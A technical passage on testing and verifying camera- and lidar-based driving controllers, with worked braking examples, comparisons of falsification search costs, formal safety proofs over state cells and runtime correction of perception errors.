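Some errors make the controller more cautious than necessary. Suppose the car is travelling at 23 m/s, needs 44.1 m to stop, and starts braking when perception reports the obstacle at that distance. If perception underestimates every distance by 20%, the car starts braking at 55.1 m and stops 11 m short of the obstacle. If it overestimates every distance by 20%, the car starts braking at 36.7 m and crashes at 9.4 m/s.

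In the lidar study, overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average in the highway scenarios. Underestimating them kept the vehicle farther from obstacles but led to 46% more emergency braking, and in stop-and-go traffic it lowered the average speed by 8%.

It isn't always obvious which direction of error is safe. Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived positions of the crossing cars, all of which came from the left. Rotating them to the right by 10, 20 and 25 degrees raised the odds of a collision to 4.1, 5.3 and 7.2 times the baseline. Rotating them to the left by up to 25 degrees had no clear effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to features of the scenario, such as the direction of traffic, so the result may not hold at another junction. The estimates are also imprecise. For a rotation of 5 degrees to the left, the data are compatible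 with odds from about a third of the baseline to twice the baseline.

Engineers can train a network to err in the safer direction by adding risk to the loss, as Corso and colleagues did. Their pendulum then lasted an average of 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500, before falling too far, compared with 234 steps when they trained on the same 10,000 noisy examples without risk in the loss.

### The crash was unavoidable

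Sometimes the system violates its specification whether or not perception is correct. A perception error then makes no difference to the outcome, but it isn't harmless in the strict sense because the run still fails.

A run can become impossible to save well before it counts as a failure. When the pendulum leans at an angle θ, gravity accelerates it away from upright at 15 sin θ radians per second squared, and its motor can counteract at most 6. If it is at rest at more than about 24 degrees, it will fall regardless of the camera's output, but the run doesn't count as a failure until 45 degrees. Corso and colleagues' aircraft can also get so close to a collision that detecting the other aircraft no longer helps.

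These errors can still make a crash worse. If the car in the braking example travels at 28 m/s, it needs 65.3 m to stop and will hit an obstacle 60 m away in any case. It hits at 8 m/s if it detects the obstacle immediately, but at 17.3 m/s if it misses it in the first seven frames. Both runs violate a specification that only forbids crashes. The robustness value doesn't reliably distinguish them either, unless the specification includes the impact speed.

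Improving another part of the car can also make these errors matter. With brakes that slow it at 7 m/s², the car needs only 56 m to stop from 28 m/s. It can now avoid the crash if it misses at most one frame, so the same seven missed frames now cause the crash. Engineers should therefore record these errors and retest them after any improvement to the brakes or the controller.

### A different speed or controller

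A label of "harmless" applies only to the conditions of the test. For the car at 23 m/s, small changes greatly affect how many missed frames it can tolerate at the start:

| Change | Harmless missed frames |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 13 |
| Speed of 25 m/s | 3 |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 3 |
| Delay of 0.5 s before braking | 1 |
| Brakes only after three detections in a row | 4 |
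| Must stay more than 5 m from the obstacle | 4 |

Waiting for three detections in a row is a common precaution against phantom objects. In the lidar study, it reduced false emergency braking by 64%. It also reduced the time to spare by two frames, as the table shows.

The stop-sign study has a similar example, in which Wang and colleagues tested one of the earlier altered signs at 35 mph. They kept the sign and detector the same but used two braking rates and several tracker settings. With braking at 6 m/s², the car never drove past the stop line. With braking at 3.4 m/s², it did so in 20% of runs with the tracker settings from Apollo and in 50% with those from Autoware, another open-source driving system. The weaker braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign much earlier.

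Changing the controller can also make errors less harmful. The lidar study tested a policy that slows the car whenever perception becomes unstable. With this policy, the share of highway runs in which a vanishing car led to a collision fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, while average travel time rose by 6.8%. The policy left more time to recover from perception errors but did not improve perception itself.

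### A different specification

Whether an error is harmful also depends on the specification. In stop-and-go traffic, the lidar study found fewer collisions after missed detections than on the highway, but the car came within 1 m of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% in the baseline. Most of these errors are harmless if the specification forbids only contact, but about a third of the runs fail if the car must stay at least 1 m away.

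Nascimento and colleagues report what looks like another example. One of the errors they tested scaled the perceived distance of every crossing car from the junction by a random factor. It didn't clearly increase collisions, but the average minimum distance to another car was 7.10 m, compared with 8.62 m in the baseline.

However, the errors can't explain the whole drop in distance. In the set of runs with permanent errors, the program activated the error in only about 18% of runs on average, but the minimum distance averaged 1.73 m less across the whole set than in the baseline. For the errors alone to cause this, the affected runs would have to lose an average of 9.5 m each, more than the 8.62 m available. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, because the odds of a collision rose only when errors were frequent.

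Whether a false alarm counts as harmless depends especially on the specification. If the specification covers only the road ahead, braking for an obstacle that isn't there looks harmless because the car has nothing to hit. Corso and colleagues likewise left false alarms out of their measure of an aircraft's risk. That makes sense for their test encounters, which involved only two aircraft, but in busier airspace an unnecessary climb could bring the aircraft closer to a third.

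When a car on a road brakes for a phantom obstacle, the danger usually comes from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 23 m/s, 20 m apart. The front car detects a phantom and brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need 44.1 m to stop once they brake, but the rear car travels another 34.5 m before it starts braking. That is more than the 20 m gap, so it hits the front car.

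A specification that includes the following car detects this failure:

G[0,T] (front(t) > 0 and rear(t) > 0)

Here front(t) and rear(t) are the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind. Because "and" takes the smaller value, the robustness value is −14.5, no matter how clear the road ahead is.

How long a phantom detection lasts matters less than how the controller responds to it. If the car brakes for only 0.3 seconds and then holds its speed, the car behind is about 2.4 m closer by the time its driver reacts, which leaves plenty of room. But some emergency braking systems don't release the brakes once they have detected a hazard, so even a brief phantom detection can bring the car to a stop.

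In the lidar study, phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds right after the false braking, which increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

When the specification changes, an engineer can often recheck old runs without simulating them again, by computing the new robustness value from the recorded distances. This doesn't work if the original simulation had no car behind, because the recording contains no value for rear(t). A change to the controller always requires new simulations. The engineer can start by inserting the recorded errors into these simulations, but if the car now takes a noticeably different path, only a run with the real network can show which errors the network would make.

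## How much the search shrinks and what it can prove

Compositional falsification can save computation in three ways. It searches only the starting conditions inside the region of uncertainty. It tests the network by itself on single images instead of whole runs. And because M+ and M− need no images, an engineer can map the region without rendering any.

Dreossi and colleagues call their approach efficient, but they don't report how many simulations their search used or how many an undivided search of the same car would need. Any estimate of the reduction must therefore come from a worked example or later experiments.

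### A search with 160,000 combinations

Suppose an engineer wants to test the braking car at 20 speeds, 20 distances up to 60 m, 20 sideways positions of the obstacle and 20 brightness levels. Testing every combination without dividing the search takes 20⁴ = 160,000 runs, all with rendered images.

The car's speed doesn't affect a still image of the obstacle, so testing the network on images first requires only 20³ = 8,000 images. If the network misreads 5% of them, 400 images are left. Testing each of these at all 20 speeds takes 8,000 runs.

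Mapping the region of uncertainty takes 800 runs without rendering, one of M+ and one of M− for each of the 400 pairs of speed and distance. If the region covers 7% of the pairs, as in the earlier braking example, it contains 28 pairs, all beyond 30 m. Only ten of the 20 distances then need images, one for each of the 400 combinations of position and brightness, or 4,000 in total. The network misreads about 20 of the 400 combinations for each of the 28 pairs, which leaves about 560 rendered runs.

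| Search | Runs without rendering | Single images | Rendered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 0 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Images first | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Region, then images | 800 | 4,000 | 560 |

If a rendered run contains 50 images and a run without rendering takes a tenth as much computation, testing images first takes as much computation in total as 8,160 rendered runs, about a twentieth of the undivided search. Using the region reduces the total to 720 rendered runs, less than a two-hundredth of the undivided search.

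The gain shrinks as the region grows. A region that covers a fifth of the pairs leaves 1,600 runs to render, and one that covers half leaves 4,000. If that half is every pair beyond 30 m, mapping the region adds nothing, because the engineer already knew that the system ignores the camera below 30 m.

The gain also depends on how often the network fails. At an error rate of 5%, an engineer who drops the distances below 30 m but skips M+ and M− needs the equivalent of 4,080 rendered runs, compared with 720 with the region. At an error rate of 0.1%, the total is 160 without the region and 171 with it, because the network leaves so few candidates that simulating all of them takes less computation than mapping the region.

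These totals are for a search that tries every combination, but a falsifier can stop at the first crash. If half of the 560 candidates crash, a random undivided search needs about 570 rendered runs to find one that does. The divided search needs the equivalent of about 83, nearly all to map the region, so it is only about seven times faster. Before finding that crash, however, the undivided search would also run into more than 200 crashes that happen even with perfect perception, if these make up 40% of the starts as before.

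The count also uses one image to represent a whole run, although a crash may require many misread images in a row. This example doesn't need that shortcut, because the obstacle's sideways position and the brightness stay the same during a run. Generating the series of 16 images described earlier for each of the 400 combinations gives 6,400 images, and a program can then look up the network's answers for any speed and starting distance. This works only because the car drives straight ahead. If it can also steer, each run has its own sequence of views, and the engineer can't prepare them all in advance.

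### Measured savings

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published measurement, from a search divided between a full simulator and a simplified one. In its tests of Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, the simplified simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles, as M+ does, and also simplifies the car's motion. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give the same verdict. During the search, a scenario runs in the simplified simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise in the full one. The classifier does much the same job as the region of uncertainty, but it learns from examples and doesn't need M−.

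In the same computing time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the full simulator alone, with 31% fewer full simulations. The gain is much smaller than in the worked example, partly because a simplified run was only 1.8 to 4 times faster than a full one. The simulators also disagreed on 21.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 37.7% for a second system, the motion planner FrenetiX. SimFusion still sent about 60% of its scenarios to the full simulator.

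The simplified simulator also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in it and reran them in the full simulator, 20% failed in the emergency braking test and 16% failed in the FrenetiX test.

Most of SimFusion's gain seems to have come from using a faster simulator at all, although the SimFusion paper credits the classifier's predictions. In the paper's control experiment, SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. In the FrenetiX test, SimFusion found 44 failures on average and the full simulator alone found 16, so random choice must have found about 36.

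Earlier work used Bayesian optimisation to combine simulators. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reported considerable computational savings from switching between a simple and a detailed simulator in three test environments. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) presents a method that chooses a simulator for each run by weighing how much computation the simpler one saves against how far its results differ from the detailed one's.

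The time saved by leaving out the images depends on how the simulator produces them. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) compares several simulation methods for driving systems that plan from an internal representation of the camera images. Its method predicts this representation directly, without generating images, and takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. Two methods that reconstruct images from recorded drives took 0.13 and 0.45 seconds, so FlowSim was roughly three to eight times faster.

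FlowSim imitates the network's perception, whereas M+ corrects it, so FlowSim could help with systems that have no point at which to insert the ground truth. The paths planned from its predictions differed from those planned from real images by roughly half a metre on average. A predictor trained to match typical representations may also fail to reproduce the rare misreadings that falsification is meant to find. Wu and colleagues also have to train a new predictor for each perception network.

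### Saving simulations without dividing the system

Some falsifiers save a lot of simulation while treating the whole system as a single unit. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) searches for positions of three obstacles that would make a simulated car crash. A neural network steers the car along a winding track using laser scans.

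Most falsifiers simulate each new scene from the beginning. This one takes an earlier scene, moves some of the obstacles, rewinds to the moment when the car would first have sensed the change, and simulates only what follows. It builds up a tree of scenes this way and mostly extends those in which the car came close to failing. On the longest of three tracks, the averages over 20 attempts were:

| Method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated |
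|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 14,411 |
| Tree search | 110 | 7,518 |

The tree search simulated 68 steps per scene, compared with 91 for random sampling, so most of its advantage came from testing fewer scenes. On the shortest track it needed 57 scenes, about as many as the 59 that Bayesian optimisation needed.

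Rewinding would save nothing in the braking example, because the obstacle is in view from the first image and a change in brightness affects every image. Rewinding could save a lot in a long drive with many obstacles. An engineer could also use it in the third step of compositional falsification, when the network is back in the loop.

None of these results shows whether dividing the system is better than searching it whole, because the experiments used different cars and counted different kinds of failure. A fair comparison would use the same car, specification, parameter ranges and search algorithm for both methods. It would also count the same kind of failure for both, such as crashes that perfect perception would prevent. Otherwise, the undivided search's total would include crashes where the car started too fast to stop even with perfect perception.

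Both searches should also have the same information. If the divided search skips distances below 30 m because the system ignores the camera there, the undivided search should skip them too. Elimelech and colleagues rank the methods they compare by how much expert knowledge each requires, since a method that uses more of it ought to do better.

The comparison also needs a common unit for all the computation, including the mapping of the region, the image tests and any rounds that found nothing. Elimelech and colleagues count control steps, because their runs differ in length and clock time depends on the hardware. For a divided search, a step that renders an image would have to count for more than a step that doesn't. Preparation also adds to the total. Collecting the training data for SimFusion's classifier took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, which raised the average time per failure from 44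 to 62 seconds even when spread over six searches.

The comparison should also count variants of the same failure only once. Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures by features such as speed and smallest distance. In the braking test, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the full simulator alone.

### What a proof would need

Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof of safety, and not just a search for crashes, if a verifier could prove properties of M+ and M− and a systematic procedure could cover the whole region of uncertainty. They leave this to future work. For a given starting condition, the argument would go as follows:

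1. If the verifier proves that the start is safe under M−, it is also safe with the real network, provided that the monotonicity condition holds, so that removing an error never turns a safe run into a crash.
2. If the start is in the region, the verifier has to show that the network is right about every image that the camera could record during the run. The run is then identical to the one under M+, so a proof that M+ is safe from this start applies to the real system too.
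3. If the start is unsafe even under M+, no proof is possible until the engineer changes the controller or makes sure that the car never gets into that situation.

The second part is strict because the proof has to cover every state that a run from the region passes through. The network may make harmless errors in some of these states, and the verifier would then have to calculate the effect of those errors on the car instead of relying on the proof for M+.

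For the simple braking car, the formulas for stopping distance are enough to prove which starting states are safe under M+ and M−. Proofs about the images are harder. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that "all images with a car 5 m ahead" has no precise mathematical definition, because such images depend on the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road.

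### Settling every cell

Cai and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce realistic images. This one turns a distance and four extra numbers into an image of a stopped car. The generator, the braking network and the equations of motion together form one function that computes the car's next state from its current state and the four numbers. A verifier can calculate bounds on this function's output for a range of inputs at once.

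They divided distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Simulations found a crash in 3,463 of them. For each remaining cell, the verifier tried to prove that the car always stops in time from anywhere in the cell. It succeeded for 2,669 and left 3,868 undecided.

A calculation for a single cell shows why so many were left. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the car's deceleration in this test as 2.53 + 5.40u m/s², where u is the braking command, from 0 to 1. One cell covers distances from 40.2 to 40.8 m and speeds from 15.0 to 15.3 m/s. If the verifier shows that every image from this cell leads to a command between 0.6 and 0.8, then after one control step of 0.05 seconds the distance is between 39.44 and 40.05 m and the speed is between 14.66 and 15.01 m/s.

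This range touches six cells, and the program continues from all six. The cell closest to the obstacle begins at 39.0 m, so the calculated minimum distance has fallen by 1.2 m, although the car can have moved at most 0.77 m. After many such steps, the calculated range reaches the obstacle even if no actual run does.

When Cai and colleagues rounded to whole cells after every step, they couldn't prove any cell safe, not even at 60 m and almost zero speed. They proved the 2,669 cells safe by combining up to three steps before rounding. With five control steps a second instead of 20, 3.5% of cells remained undecided, although the car braked slightly worse.

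Akinwande and colleagues classified all 10,000 cells as safe or unsafe. They simulated 5,000 random samples from each cell and marked the cell as unsafe if any of them crashed. For the others, they calculated bounds step by step and split a cell into smaller pieces when the bounds were too loose. If that failed, they worked backwards, calculating which states could lead to a crash and showing that the car could not be in any of them after a certain step. They found 3,464 cells unsafe and proved 6,536 safe, 3,774 of them by the backward method. This took 1,043 hours of computation on a graphics processor.

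Simple bounds in the spirit of M+ and M− would settle much of this without looking at an image. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even if the network never brakes, and at 7.93 m/s² if it always brakes fully. So it stops in time whatever the network does when

v²/5.06 ≤ d

and it crashes whatever the network does when

v²/15.86 > d

The first condition covers about 39% of the rectangle of speeds and distances and the second about 32%, which leaves about 30% where perception can affect the outcome. This argument doesn't need the monotonicity condition, because it allows any command at every step. It also shows that in most of the unsafe cells, which make up 35% of the total, no perception network could have prevented the crash. The saving in computing time may be well below 70%, though, because easy cells take little time to verify. Akinwande and colleagues spent less than 10 of the 1,043 hours on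 the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved.

### What the guarantees assume about perception

A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image of a car in fog, the proof does not cover fog. In Cai and colleagues' generator, the four extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions their range represents.

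For a colour version of the test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator with a small network whose only extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so the proof covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. It allows the sun's height to change arbitrarily from one image to the next, and so covers both persistent and intermittent errors. It therefore needs neither the monotonicity condition nor the assumption, common in perception error models, that misses are independent. But it doesn't cover rain or an obstacle of an unfamiliar colour.

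The new network's images are also closer to the originals. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, they scored 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the earlier colour generator. However, the originals are simulated images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to a real camera. They settled 82% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

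Making a perception network easy to verify can make it less accurate. In about ten hours of computation, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with a simple network that misjudged distances by 0.38 m on average. They proved only ten cells safe with a larger network of a more modern type, whose average error was 0.17 m.

An engineer can also build the model of perception from recorded outputs, without generating any images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range for the probability of each perception output in each state. It then calculates the lowest probability of a safe run within those ranges, much as in the conservative braking model described earlier. When the system moves to a new environment, the method uses fresh data to calculate how likely the true probabilities there are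 to lie within the same ranges.

Suppose the original data put the probability of a miss in one state between 2% and 6%. In a new town, the detector misses 50 of 1,000 obstacles. With no prior opinion about the miss rate, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 90% that the true rate is within that range. With 70 misses, that probability falls to about 8%. A full model has many states, and the true probabilities must all lie within their ranges at once.

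The result is a guarantee such as "with 90% confidence, at least 99% of runs in this town are safe". Wider ranges are more likely to include the new environment, but they lower the share of runs that the method can guarantee to be safe. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that must build momentum to climb a hill, both much simpler than traffic.

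### Correcting perception while the car drives

The same division can also make a car safer while it is driving. Miao and colleagues tested this on a car that has to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They first ran the equivalent of M+, giving the controllers ground truth, and the car was safe in all 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine combinations with clear skies. Since the controllers worked whenever their input was correct, Miao and colleagues left them unchanged and corrected the input at runtime, which made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe.

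A moving car has no access to the ground truth, only to its own perception output y. Miao and colleagues used about 5,000 recorded pairs of outputs and true states to train a network that estimates which true states could have produced a given output. From these, the program picks the most dangerous one that the car can still handle and passes it to the controller:

x̂ = argmax J(x) over x ∈ P(y) ∩ R

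Here P(y) is the set of possible true states, R is the control invariant set (the states from which the right actions keep the car safe indefinitely), and J is a measure of risk. For example, if perception reports a car 50 m ahead in fog, and the true distance could be anything from 38 to 55 m, the controller acts as if the distance were 38 m. In the rescued scenarios, this caution made the drive only 2.8% longer on average.

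Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two further conditions. First, the set P(y) must always contain the true state, as it did for 91.2% of their test data. Second, any action that keeps the car safe in a more dangerous state must also keep it safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is plausible when one car follows another, because braking for a vehicle 38 m away is also safe if the vehicle is 50 m away. It fails for the car crossing a road in front of a truck. If the truck might be close, the car should stop if it is still at the line, but a correction that makes it stop in the middle of the road could cause the crash.
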